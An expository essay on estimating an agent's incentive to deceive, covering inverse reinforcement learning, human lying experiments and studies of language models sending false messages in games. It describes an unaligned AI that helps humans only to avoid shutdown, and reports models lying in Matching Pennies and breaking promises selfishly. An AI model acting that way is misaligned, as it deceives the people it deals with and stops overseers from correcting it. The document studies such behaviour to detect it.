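An agent might promise 5 tokens in every round of the public goods game and always contribute them. It may worry about its reputation, or care about the other players' payoffs. It may wrongly believe that the pool quadruples, in which case it would get back 1.33 tokens for each one it contributes. Or it may do whatever it has announced. These explanations fit the record equally well, but they predict different behavior in the last round, when reputation no longer matters.

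Economists who study choices over time have the same difficulty. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers cannot infer an agent's rewards, its beliefs and the weight it gives the future all from its choices unless they add restrictions. A model with the wrong rewards can fit past choices perfectly and still mispredict what happens when conditions change. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, adds that a learned reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model omits. An observer who didn't know about the mistake over the pool would conclude that the agent was generous.

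Some of the ambiguity does not affect an incentive test. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that expert behaviour identifies a reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". Roughly, giving an agent a bonus for reaching a position and taking it back when the agent leaves would change none of its choices. Measuring the deception incentive means comparing two actions from the same position, so these bonuses cancel out as long as the comparison includes future payoffs and the rules stay the same.

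*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function together with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Consider a supplier with forty pumps that always writes "last unit". Several accounts fit:

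- It wants money and pursues it competently.
- It wants to lose money and systematically does the opposite of what would achieve that.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these words whatever the reward.
- It wants only to write these words.

Saying that a supplier wants to lose money explains its behaviour about as simply as saying that it wants to make money, since the only change is a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner. Explanations in which the supplier wants nothing, or wants only to write these words, are among the simplest of all, because they require little more than a description of the behaviour. But if a believed lie raises the price by $20, the deception incentive is $20 for a supplier that wants to make money, −$20 for one that wants to lose it, and zero for one that wants nothing.

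Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. They concede that one could design a programming language in which the true account is the shortest. They conjecture that a realistic account of human motives is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with examples. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of human bias would have to include such details. The result that simplicity cannot separate a reward from its opposite does not depend on this conjecture.

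People nevertheless judge one another's motives every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how rational they are, and that they did not learn these from observation alone. It seems safe to assume that a commercial agent is meant to make money, but less safe to assume that it is competent. Shi and colleagues found that when models missed deviations that would have helped them without hurting the group, it was mostly in games where they had to choose the best of several numbers. An agent may therefore keep a promise because it failed to work out that breaking it would be to its advantage.

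### Assumptions, experiments and bounds

One remedy is to assume values for some of the unknowns. A buyer might set the supplier's payoff from saying nothing at zero and measure the other payoffs against it, or use a value of η from similar suppliers. Known payoffs can also help to infer beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a server who gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The server's choices are evidence of what the server believes if the reward is known and the possible beliefs are restricted.

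Another remedy is to watch the agent under varied conditions. Suppose a buyer checks the stock after half of all "last unit" messages, and the supplier's behaviour implies that a lie gains it $5 on average. The supplier might gain $20 when the buyer doesn't check and lose $10 when it does, or gain $10 and lose nothing. Both average $5, so the buyer can't tell them apart by watching more sales at the same rate of checking. But a buyer who wants to deter lies needs to know which is true, because checking more than two-thirds of the time is enough in the first case, while in the second lying is profitable unless the buyer checks every time. If the buyer checks 80 percent of the time for a while, lying loses the supplier $4 on average in the first case and gains it $2 in the second, so its behaviour should begin to show which is true.

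*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves a general version of this. In its model, a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. In some games, the leader cannot be sure of choosing a good policy later, even after unlimited observations of the follower's response to one fixed policy. The paper's algorithm keeps changing the leader's policy to the one expected to be most informative given the estimate so far. The leader's loss from misjudging the follower then shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations halve it. In a simulation of rangers and poachers, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned from samples of equilibrium play.

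The proof requires a follower that always gives its noisy best response to the current policy, but a supplier that noticed the buyer's experiment could behave well until it was over. Varying the conditions also doesn't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because a supplier that wants to lose money but always fails to do so would behave like a greedy one no matter how often the buyer checked.

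The remaining option is to estimate a range of possible payoffs instead of a single answer. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) estimates the set of payoffs consistent with observed equilibrium play. When the play is an exact equilibrium, the number of observations needed can be infinite, so the guarantee covers only cases where players choose each action they use with at least some minimum probability.

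Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on what an observer can predict about an AI that moves to a new setting. In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. It knows exactly how well each treatment works for its present patients. An observer wants to predict what it will prescribe to patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the AI that fit everything the observer has seen but favour opposite treatments. With outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the AI's preference for one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Under their criterion, an observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative beats it in every model that fits the data, so the observer can't rule out either treatment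 here.

### Whose gain to estimate when the sender is an AI agent

It is fairly clear whose payoffs matter when the sender is a human trader, but a buyer assessing an AI agent's incentives could look at the goal in its instructions, the dispositions the model acquired in training, or the commercial interest of the company that operates it. These incentives can conflict.

Suppose the supplier's agent is instructed to get the highest price on each sale, and a "last unit" lie raises the price by $20 if the buyer believes it. Suppose also that half of all deceived customers find out, and each of them then takes away $50 of future business. The lie loses the company $5 on average, since the expected loss of $25 exceeds the $20 gain. A buyer who considered only the company's interest would therefore trust the message and overpay. The model's dispositions could make the lie more or less likely,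 since training might have made it reluctant to state falsehoods, or left it with a habit of sales talk that it uses even when the buyer has already agreed to the price.

For a single message, the instructions and the model's dispositions matter most, because they produce the text. The company's interest matters more over months, because the company can rewrite the instructions or change the model if it loses customers over lies. Outsiders can also estimate this interest most easily, so a buyer may rely on it too much. It is safer to calculate the incentive separately for the instructions and for the company, and to trust a flag more when both are positive.

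### A causal definition of the incentive to deceive

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) was published a year before the definitions of belief and intention described earlier, and it defines an incentive to deceive without referring to beliefs. It compares the game with a version in which the receiver can see the hidden fact.

In the paper's main example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with a human's preferences, and only the AI knows which. It decides whether to help humans, and the human then shuts it down or leaves it running. An aligned AI gets 1 for helping and −1 for not helping, and an unaligned one gets the reverse. Either type also gets 10 if it stays on and −10 if the human shuts it down. The human gets 1 for leaving an aligned AI running or shutting down an unaligned one, and −1 otherwise. In one equilibrium, both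 types of AI help, and the human would shut the AI down only if it didn't help. An unaligned AI earns −1 + 10 = 9 by helping and would earn 1 − 10 = −9 by not helping, so its incentive to deceive, measured in payoffs, is 9 − (−9) = 18.

Ward and colleagues check three conditions:

1. Influence: the human's decision would change if the AI followed some worse policy. If only aligned AIs helped, the human would shut down half of all AIs instead of none.
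2. Signalling: this influence disappears if the human can see the AI's type. The human would then decide by type and ignore the AI's conduct, so the conduct must have worked by affecting what the human inferred.
3. Deception: the human acts differently from how it would act if it could see the type. It leaves unaligned AIs running.

The definition identifies whether there is an incentive but doesn't measure how large it is. Applying it requires a full model of the game, and the result can depend on which equilibrium the players are in. Ward and colleagues consider the definition's breadth both a strength and a weakness. In another example, an AI predicts whether a diamond is in a vault. Its reward is 1 for a prediction in precise coordinates that the human cannot understand and 0 for a plain answer, so it gives coordinates and the human has to guess. This meets the definition, although the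 AI gains nothing from the human's mistake. The definition also covers an AI that withholds an intelligence report it has never read, because it wants to prevent a nuclear launch and the human will not launch without the report.

An incentive test would miss the vault case. A model can leave its users misinformed simply because training rewarded the wrong kind of answer, and the test would estimate its gain from being believed as zero.

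### How well language models infer motives

When there is no contract or simulator, a buyer might ask a language model to infer a sender's motives from its record. *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this fairly directly, with players whose choices reflected motives such as greed and risk aversion. The best models predicted the players' actions about as accurately as people did, but their accuracy did not improve over repeated rounds. They also failed to recognize a player's motives and apply them to the same player in a different game, and an incentive test requires applying known motives to a new situation.

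*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for some models. In one of its games, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. People and models played the employee against a program that adapted to their expectations. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in this game, and in rock-paper-scissors it adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and outperformed people. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned less than people in the employee game, but improved when the researchers had them predict the employer's move before choosing. Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were right less often than chance, so high earnings are weak evidence that a model has understood its opponent.

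In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) distinguish understanding an opponent from playing well against it. They used a hide-and-seek game with programmed opponents whose beliefs they could read exactly. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7 percent of test decisions when it wasn't given those beliefs and in 96.3 percent when it was. The gap is large, though the test covered only 54 decisions in each condition. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 estimated the opponent's beliefs from the history of play, and its squared error was about twice that of always answering 50 percent.

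These last two studies concern what an opponent believes or will do next, which is not quite the same as what it wants. Still, the results suggest that buyers should give a model whatever payoffs they know and be wary of motives it infers by itself.

It may also help to split the work between a language model and a probability calculation. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) have a language model propose hypotheses about an agent's mental states, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each given the agent's actions. Suppose a model proposes that a pump adviser earns either commission or a flat fee. An adviser on commission would recommend the bigger of two pumps 80 percent of the time, and one on a flat fee would do so 50 percent of the time. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely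 and the adviser recommends the bigger pump in four cases out of five, the probability of commission rises to 72 percent. The calculation is easy to check, but it covers only the motives the model proposed.

### Testing whether a flag survives other payoffs

Since most payoff estimates are uncertain, a buyer should find out how far an estimate could be wrong before a flag stops making sense. The rule that Bellot and colleagues use for ruling out decisions can be adapted for this purpose:

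1. Write the deception incentive as a formula, with a letter for each uncertain quantity.
2. Give each quantity a range that the contract, the sender's record or similar cases can justify.
3. Calculate the incentive for combinations of values, as well as for one change at a time.
4. Keep the flag if the incentive is positive throughout. If it is negative throughout, the payoffs support the promise.
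5. If the sign changes, look for evidence about the quantity that changes it.

In the public goods game, let L be the future loss from a damaged reputation, and let w be the weight the sender gives to each token the other players lose. Breaking a promise of 5 costs the other two players 2.5 each, so

deception incentive = 2.5 − L − 5w

| | L = 0 | L = 2 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
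| w = 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

A reputation loss of 2 or a weight of 0.2 alone leaves the incentive positive, but together they make it negative. A buyer who varied one quantity at a time would have missed this. In the last round, L is zero and the flag remains for any weight below 0.5. In an early round, the buyer would need to know how the group has treated players who broke their word to estimate L.

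The ranges cannot include everything that fits the sender's record. Armstrong and Mindermann's supplier that wants to lose money also fits it, and if the buyer allowed for that possibility, it would have to drop every flag. The buyer has to assume that the supplier does not want to lose money, and should state that assumption when it reports the result.

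## Allowing for senders who stay honest when lying pays

A buyer can get the supplier's payoffs right and still misjudge the message, because some suppliers won't lie for $20. Economists call this unwillingness to lie for gain lying aversion. In the example, the share of false "last unit" messages depended heavily on how many suppliers were opportunists, and those numbers were made up. Experimenters have measured real rates of lying, mostly with students and small sums of money, and they disagree about how much the size of the gain affects those rates.

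### Gneezy's experiment

The economist Uri Gneezy's 2005 paper *Deception: The Role of Consequences* describes a much-copied experiment on this question. Two players earned money according to option A or option B. The receiver chose the option, but only the sender knew what each one paid, and the receiver never found out. The receiver's only information was a message from the sender naming one option as the better one for the receiver. Option A always paid the receiver more and option B always paid the sender more, so a sender who recommended B was lying. About four in five receivers followed the message, and most senders expected them to.

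Gneezy also needed to know how many people wanted option B, since some might turn it down out of kindness. Gneezy therefore had other participants choose between A and B for themselves and a partner who had no say. Their choice took effect 80 percent of the time, to match the chance that a receiver would follow a message. Each pair of amounts below gives the sender's payoff first.

| Option A | Option B | Senders who lied | People who chose B outright | First share ÷ second |
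|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% | 55% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% | 41% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 90% | 58% |

In the first two rows, a successful lie gains the sender $1. It costs the receiver $1 in the first row and $10 in the second, and lying falls by half. From the second row to the third, the sender's gain rises from $1 to $10 while the receiver's loss stays at $10, and lying triples. In every row, far more people took option B when they could simply choose it than lied to get it.

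Gneezy concluded that people weigh their dislike of lying against what the lie brings them and what it costs the other person. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception: The Role of Guilt*, argue that guilt can account for this pattern. In their theory, a sender dislikes leaving the receiver with less than the receiver expected. Suppose a sender feels 20 cents' worth of guilt for every dollar of disappointment, and the receiver expects the higher of its two possible payments. In the first row, lying brings the sender $1 and only $0.20 worth of guilt, so the sender lies. In the second row, the guilt is $2 and the gain is still $1, so the sender stays honest. In the third, the guilt is still $2 but the gain is $10, so the sender lies. The theory also allows for situations in which people lie without discomfort. It is harder to apply here because Gneezy's receivers did not know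 the amounts, so we can only guess what they expected or what senders thought they expected.

### Whether a bigger gain produces more lies

The last column of the table suggests a simpler account. Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, argue that Gneezy's data fit a population in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome of lying to that of telling the truth. If each group makes up about half the population, the lying rate should be half the share who want option B, or 33, 21 and 45 percent for the three rows. The actual rates were 36, 17 and 52 percent. With 75 senders and 50 choosers in each row, chance could easily produce differences of this size. Hurkens and Kartik then ran similar experiments and could not reject this account there either.

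If Gneezy is right, a detector should raise its estimate of the chance of a lie as the sender's potential gain grows, and lower it as the harm to the receiver grows. If Hurkens and Kartik are right, it should estimate the probability that the sender would prefer the result of a successful lie, then halve it. The stakes would still matter, but only by changing how many people want that result. At a gain of $10, 90 percent already want it. A gain of $1,000 could raise that to at most 100 percent, so the predicted lying rate would rise from 45 percent to no more than 50 percent. A buyer whose suspicion kept growing with the sums would raise more and more false alarms.

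Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, tested the two accounts against each other. They asked 261 people, mostly students, to play a chief executive announcing quarterly earnings. The true figure was 31 cents a share, the market expected 35, and the executive could announce either. Announcing 35 always paid 1.50 Swiss francs, while announcing 31 paid between 0.30 and 1.50 francs, so telling the truth cost between 0 and 1.20 francs. A computer played the market, so no partner could lose money and kindness could not affect the choice. The share of truth-tellers fell as the cost rose, whereas under the two-type account it should have been the same at every positive cost. Still, 32 percent of participants gave up money to tell the truth.

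This is fairly good evidence against a strict division into two types. How far it applies to larger sums is less clear, because the most anyone could gain from a single false announcement was a little over a dollar. Participants also answered for all five payoffs in a list, which may have encouraged some to think of honesty as having a price. The two-type account could still be a useful approximation if many people are close to one type or the other.

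### Lies that nobody can check

Gneezy could see who had lied, because the experimenter knew the payoffs. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, removed that possibility. They had students in Zurich roll a die in private and type in the result of the first roll. A roll of 1 paid 1 Swiss franc, then worth about 80 cents, and so on up to 5 francs for a 5, but a 6 paid nothing. No one could tell whether a particular student had lied. Since a fair die shows each number a sixth of the time, though, the experimenters could measure lying in the group as a whole. This is what 389 first-time participants claimed:

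| Payoff claimed (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Share if all were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Presumably nobody lies to get nothing, so the 6.4 percent who claimed 0 were honest people with bad luck. Honest people roll all six numbers equally often, so they should make up about 6 × 6.4 = 39 percent of participants. The share of people who always claim the maximum can be estimated from the surplus of 5-franc claims, which is 18.3 percentage points. One in six of these people will really have rolled a 5 and will not show up in the surplus, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi multiply by 6/5 and get at most 22 percent. Many of the others lied without claiming the maximum, which is why claims of 4 francs are also far too common.

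At most 16.7 percentage points of the 35 percent who claimed 5 francs can have been telling the truth, so at least about 52 percent of those claims were lies. At least 39 percent of the claims to 4 francs were lies too. A detector that knew only the payoffs and flagged only the most profitable claim could be wrong about nearly half the claims it flagged, and it would miss everyone who falsely claimed 4 francs.

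Tripling the payoffs did not clearly change this pattern, and neither did a procedure with sealed envelopes that kept the experimenters from learning even what each person had claimed. Modesty explains little of the restraint, because when 34 students could simply name their payoff without rolling anything, 85 percent took the full 5 francs.

Students made high claims more often once they had experience. Among 111 who took part twice, the share claiming 4 or 5 francs rose from 52 percent the first time to 77 percent the second, when an estimated 27 percent were honest. A supplier who sells pumps every week may therefore be less honest than a first-time participant in a laboratory.

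*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies that used this method or close variants, such as private coin flips. The studies had 44,390 participants in 47 countries. The paper put average claims on a scale where 0 is the average payoff from honest reporting and 1 means that everyone claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the maximum payoff was $1, the average participant earned 62 cents, compared with about 50 cents for honest reporting.

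The potential gain ranged from a few cents to $50 and made almost no difference to the score. An extra dollar lowered the score by 0.005 in comparisons between studies and raised it by 0.003 within them. Even if the second figure is right, a gain of $20 would raise the score by only 0.06. Repetition within an experiment was associated with slightly lower claims, unlike in Zurich, possibly because a long run of winning coin flips looks suspicious, while a student who returns for a separate session starts afresh.

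A score of 0.234 could come from a quarter of people lying fully or from a larger number lying a little, so it does not mean that three-quarters of people are honest. The Zurich figures suggest a mixture. Abeler and colleagues found that fewer than 1 in 20 people who reported many coin flips in a row claimed to have won every time.

### The part played by reputation

Some people may stay honest because they dislike lying, and others because they dislike looking like liars. Abeler and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,600 participants to separate these motives. In one, people drew from an urn in private and reported whether they had drawn a winning or a losing outcome. When the share of winning outcomes in the urn rose from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who falsely reported a win rose by almost 30 percentage points. The money at stake was the same, but claiming a win looks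 less suspicious when most people win. In another experiment, a computer made the draw and kept a record, and participants lied less, although a double-blind procedure protected them from later consequences.

A purely private aversion to lying explains neither result. Only two of the models that Abeler and colleagues considered passed their tests, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest. The wish to seem honest makes the lying rate depend on the circumstances, so a buyer should expect more lies when a claim is ordinary and no record could contradict it.

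Fear of exposure may also hide the effect of larger payoffs. In *Incentives and Cheating*, Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) had participants think of a number, roll a die, and then say whether the two matched. A hidden camera could record the roll but not the thought, so no one could be caught lying. People lied more as the payoff grew in this version, although payoffs had little effect in a more ordinary version of the task. One explanation is that bigger prizes make lying more tempting but also make people more afraid of exposure, and that these effects roughly cancel out in most die-roll experiments. If so, a buyer can learn little from the flat result in the 90 studies about senders who are certain that no one will ever check.

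It may tell a buyer little about negotiation, either. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled several hundred experiments of four kinds, including games like Gneezy's. Larger rewards increased dishonesty in those games but not in tasks where people report to an experimenter. A supplier's agent talking to a buyer is closer to the games. But the two-type account could still explain the increase, because a larger reward in such games can also change how many people want the outcome at all. The finding therefore does not settle the argument between Gneezy and his critics.

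Senders lied in 51 percent of cases in the games that Gerlach and colleagues reviewed, but only about 30 percent of participants lied in coin-flip tasks. Both numbers are rough, because results varied widely between experiments, participants were more dishonest in laboratories than in field settings, and there were signs that journals had published a skewed selection of results. The rate for the games may also understate how many senders wanted to deceive, because some tell the truth hoping the receiver will do the opposite.

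### Inflated claims that a buyer can discount

The lies discussed so far have been choices among a few fixed messages, but a supplier's agent that recommends a pump size can exaggerate by any amount. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory in the laboratory. As in the experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, senders revealed more information, and receivers relied on their messages more, than even the most informative equilibrium allows.

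Cai and Wang explain the extra honesty by limited reasoning, as Crawford does, and by occasional mistakes in choosing, so it need not come from conscience. It may also fade. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two rival senders with private information about their own preferences sent messages to the same receiver. At first the senders revealed more than equilibrium predicts, but they exaggerated more over time and communication broke down.

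Another way to explain the extra information is to give the sender a cost of lying that grows with the size of the lie. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani took this approach in 2007, and Kartik developed it in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009). The pump example shows how it works. With s, a and b as before (the right size, the buyer's order and the agent's bias), let m be the size that the agent writes, and let k measure how much it dislikes misstating the size:

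supplier's loss = (a − s − b)² + k · (m − s)²

Suppose the buyer subtracts a fixed amount d from whatever it reads, so that a = m − d. The agent minimizes its loss by choosing m so that

(m − d − s − b) + k · (m − s) = 0

The buyer's subtraction is correct if d equals the actual exaggeration, m − s. Putting that into the equation leaves −b + k · d = 0, so

d = b / k

With b = 0.12 and k = 1, an agent that knows s is 0.40 writes "0.52". The buyer subtracts 0.12 and orders 0.40. With k = 0.5, the agent writes "0.64", and the buyer subtracts 0.24 and again orders 0.40. When lying carried no penalty, every subtraction led to a larger exaggeration, and exact figures became useless. Here the exaggeration stops growing because each further step away from the truth adds a larger penalty than the one before.

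All of these messages are lies, but they don't mislead a buyer who knows b and k. A detector that flagged them would always be correct, but its flags would give the buyer no useful information beyond what it already gets from the subtraction. The agent still bears the cost of lying and doesn't get a larger order by doing so.

In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) study a related model and find a paradox that also holds here. As the penalty for lying shrinks towards zero, messages can still reveal everything, but the exaggeration and the burden on the sender grow without limit. With k = 0.01, the agent would write a figure 12 units too high on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. Real scales have an upper end, so here too the agent would run out of larger numbers to write.

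Bertomeu and Cheynel also distinguish a cost of saying something untrue from a cost of leaving the receiver with a false belief. In their model, words fit the facts imperfectly. A higher cost of untruth makes senders exaggerate less but also stick to wording that conveys less. A higher cost of deceiving makes messages more informative and more inflated, because the sender cares about what the receiver will conclude, not whether the words are exact. The guilt-averse sender that Battigalli and colleagues describe is closer to the second case.

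Discounting goes wrong when the buyer misjudges how much the sender minds lying. Suppose the buyer always subtracts 0.12. An agent with k = 0.5 that has noticed this will write "0.56" and get an order of 0.44, which is 0.04 too large. An agent that refuses to misstate anything will write "0.40" and get an order of 0.28, which is 0.12 too small. The error is three times as big even though the second agent told the truth. As Bertomeu and Cheynel point out, a literally true message can deceive a receiver who expects exaggeration.

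### Turning a lying rate into a probability

A claim such as "this pump is sound" leaves nothing to subtract, because a pump is sound or it is not. The buyer needs the chance that the claim is a lie. Suppose half of all used pumps are sound, every seller of a sound pump says so, and a share L of the sellers of bad pumps say the same. Among all sellers, one half make the claim truthfully and L/2 make it falsely, so

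chance that "it is sound" is a lie = (L/2) / (1/2 + L/2) = L / (1 + L)

A detector that uses only payoffs sets L to 1, since every seller of a bad pump profits from lying. The table shows the results for 200 sellers when L is lower. The last column assumes that the buyer inspects every pump that a seller calls sound. It also assumes that an inspection, like the stock count for the "last unit" claim, costs $5 and saves $20 when the claim is false.

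| L | Claims of "sound" | False claims | Chance of a lie | Result of inspecting them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 50% | gains $1,000 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% | gains $250 |
| 0.25 | 125 | 25 | 20% | loses $125 |

Suppose the buyer assumes that L is 1 when it is really 0.25. It believes that each claim has a 50 percent chance of being false, so it treats all 125 as suspicious. It catches 25 liars but accuses 100 honest sellers, and it spends more on inspections than it saves. With these costs, the opposite mistake is worse, because a buyer who assumes 0.25 when L is really 1 will inspect nothing and miss out on $1,000. Inspection breaks even when L is one third, and the measured human rates fall on both sides of that.

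Gneezy's results show that the decision to inspect can be close. If sellers of bad pumps lied at the rates in his three treatments, the chance of a lie would be 26 percent in the first, 15 percent in the second and 34 percent in the third. Inspection pays when the chance is above 25 percent, so the buyer should inspect in the first case but not in the second, even though the seller gains $1 from the lie in both. A buyer who estimated only the seller's gain would treat these two cases alike. The buyer must also consider its own loss, which it usually knows better than anyone.

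L can also change with the share of sound pumps, because of the concern for reputation that Abeler and colleagues found. If a share g of pumps is sound, the formula becomes

chance of a lie = (1 − g) · L / (g + (1 − g) · L)

Suppose that in one market 10 percent of pumps are sound and 30 percent of sellers of bad pumps lie, while in a second market 60 percent of pumps are sound and 60 percent of sellers of bad pumps lie. The chance that a claim that a pump is sound is false is 73 percent in the first market and 29 percent in the second. Sellers of bad pumps lie twice as often in the second market, but the buyer has much less reason to doubt any one claim because many more of the claims are true.

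If the buyer has dealt with a seller before, it can use the seller's record instead of an average. On the two-type account with half of people in each group, L is 0.5 for a stranger. A seller caught in one profitable lie must belong to the group that lies whenever it wants the result, so L becomes 1 and the chance of a lie rises from 33 to 50 percent. A seller who once admitted a fault, despite preferring the result that hiding it would have brought, must be one who never lies, so the chance drops to zero. If willingness to lie varies by degrees, as the results of Gibson and colleagues suggest, the buyer learns less from a single episode. Someone who lied for $500 might well tell the truth when only $5 is at stake, so the buyer should give most weight to past cases in which the gain was similar.

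Inspections are the most direct way to estimate L for a group of sellers. If half of pumps are sound and a buyer finds that 10 of 40 randomly chosen claims are false, then L = 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. With only 40 inspections, though, the true share of false claims could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 40 percent, which puts L between about 0.17 and 0.67. Inspecting every pump would lose money at the lower figure and make money at the higher one. The buyer would need several hundred inspections to narrow the range much. If the sellers are AI agents, the buyer should sample claims made by AI agents, because rates measured on students may not apply to them.

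## Measuring whether language models follow their incentives when they speak

A buyer who wants to apply lying rates to AI agents needs to know how often the model behind an agent makes false statements, and whether it makes more of them when they would benefit the agent. If a supplier's agent falsely wrote "last unit" in 30 percent of cases, whether or not the claim could raise the price, estimating its incentive to deceive would not help the buyer judge when the claim was false. Researchers have looked for a connection between incentives and false statements by putting models into games with known payoffs and comparing their statements with the truth.

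### False messages in games with two choices

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested 18 models from 2023 to 2025, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-30B, in games where each of two players picks A or B. The prompt told the model to maximize its own points and did not mention deception. In the standard version, the model chose first and then wrote a free-form message to the other player, who was to choose last without seeing the model's choice, so the message reported something only the model knew. People and a separate model read each message to see which option it named, and a trial counted as a mismatch if the model had chosen the other one.

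The main game was Matching Pennies. The model gets 20 points if both players choose the same option, and the other player gets 20 if they choose differently. If the model has picked A and the other player believes it, that player picks B and the model gets nothing. If the other player wrongly believes that the model picked B, that player picks A and the model gets 20. Taylor and Bergen compared this game with four variations, running each version 144 times per model:

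| Change to the standard game | Models with significantly fewer mismatches |
|---|---|
| Every outcome pays zero | 11 of 18 |
| The payoffs are those of a stag hunt | 4 of 18 |
| The other player has already chosen | 11 of 18 |
| The prompt adds "Remember that lying is morally wrong" | 8 of 18 |

With this many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance. Taylor and Bergen therefore applied the Bonferroni–Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests, to the effect of payoffs. The effect remained significant in Claude 3 Opus, Gemma 3 12B, Magistral Small and Qwen3-30B Thinking. These are the four models that had fewer mismatches in both the zero-payoff game and the stag hunt. Applying the same correction across all 18 models to the other two results leaves a significant effect in nine of the 11 models that responded to turn order and seven of the eight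 that responded to the reminder.

The turn-order result is the most encouraging for an incentive test. The points at stake were the same in both versions, but a message sent after the other player had chosen could no longer affect the outcome. A model with a fixed habit of naming the wrong option would have named it equally often in both versions.

The stag hunt result is harder to interpret. Across all models, a model announced the cooperative option and chose the safe one in 244 trials, and did the reverse in only 66. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves, much as Artemis says "stag" and hunts rabbits. But in their version of the game the safe option pays the same whatever the partner does, so a model that had chosen it gained nothing by misleading its partner. A detector based on payoffs would have missed these false messages. Taylor and Bergen also mention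 a more mundane explanation, that models may handle the numbers poorly.

In Matching Pennies, the highest mismatch rate for any model was roughly 50 percent, which is worse for the listener than a higher rate would be. Suppose a model picks A and B equally often. If its messages are false 80 percent of the time, the listener can win four games out of five by assuming the opposite of what the model says. If they are false 20 percent of the time, the listener can win just as often by believing them. At 50 percent, a model that says "I chose B" is equally likely to have chosen A or B, so the message carries no information. This is the babbling that theory predicts between opponents, and a detector that flagged every such message would be right half the time.

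A model that picks its words at random could also have a mismatch rate near 50 percent, but it would produce just as many mismatches when every outcome pays zero. Eleven models produced fewer mismatches in that case. With 144 trials, the margin of error around 50 percent is plus or minus about eight points. Taylor and Bergen do not claim that any model had worked out the equilibrium.

Models that scored higher on two reasoning benchmarks tended to show a bigger gap between Matching Pennies and the zero-payoff game, with rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.53. Magistral Small and Qwen3-30B Thinking, which were trained to reason at length before answering, also sent substantially more false messages in Matching Pennies than their ordinary counterparts. If this pattern holds for newer models, incentives should predict the behaviour of capable models better than that of weak ones. However, the evidence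 is only correlational, and behaviour did not vary consistently with model size within the Gemma 3 family.

### Promises that the researchers assigned

The formula for the deception incentive comes from an experiment in which Shi and colleagues studied promises. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its "actual action and brief reasoning". They ran six games with three to five players on nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two sizes of Qwen3. Each model answered every situation five times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

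On average, the models broke the promise in 56.6 percent of situations. The rate ranged from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues sorted the broken promises by their effect on the player and on the group, assuming that everyone else kept their word. They then calculated how often models broke a promise in each way when the situation allowed it:

| Type | Effect on the player | Effect on the group | How often models did it when they could |
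|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | No better off | 19.3% |

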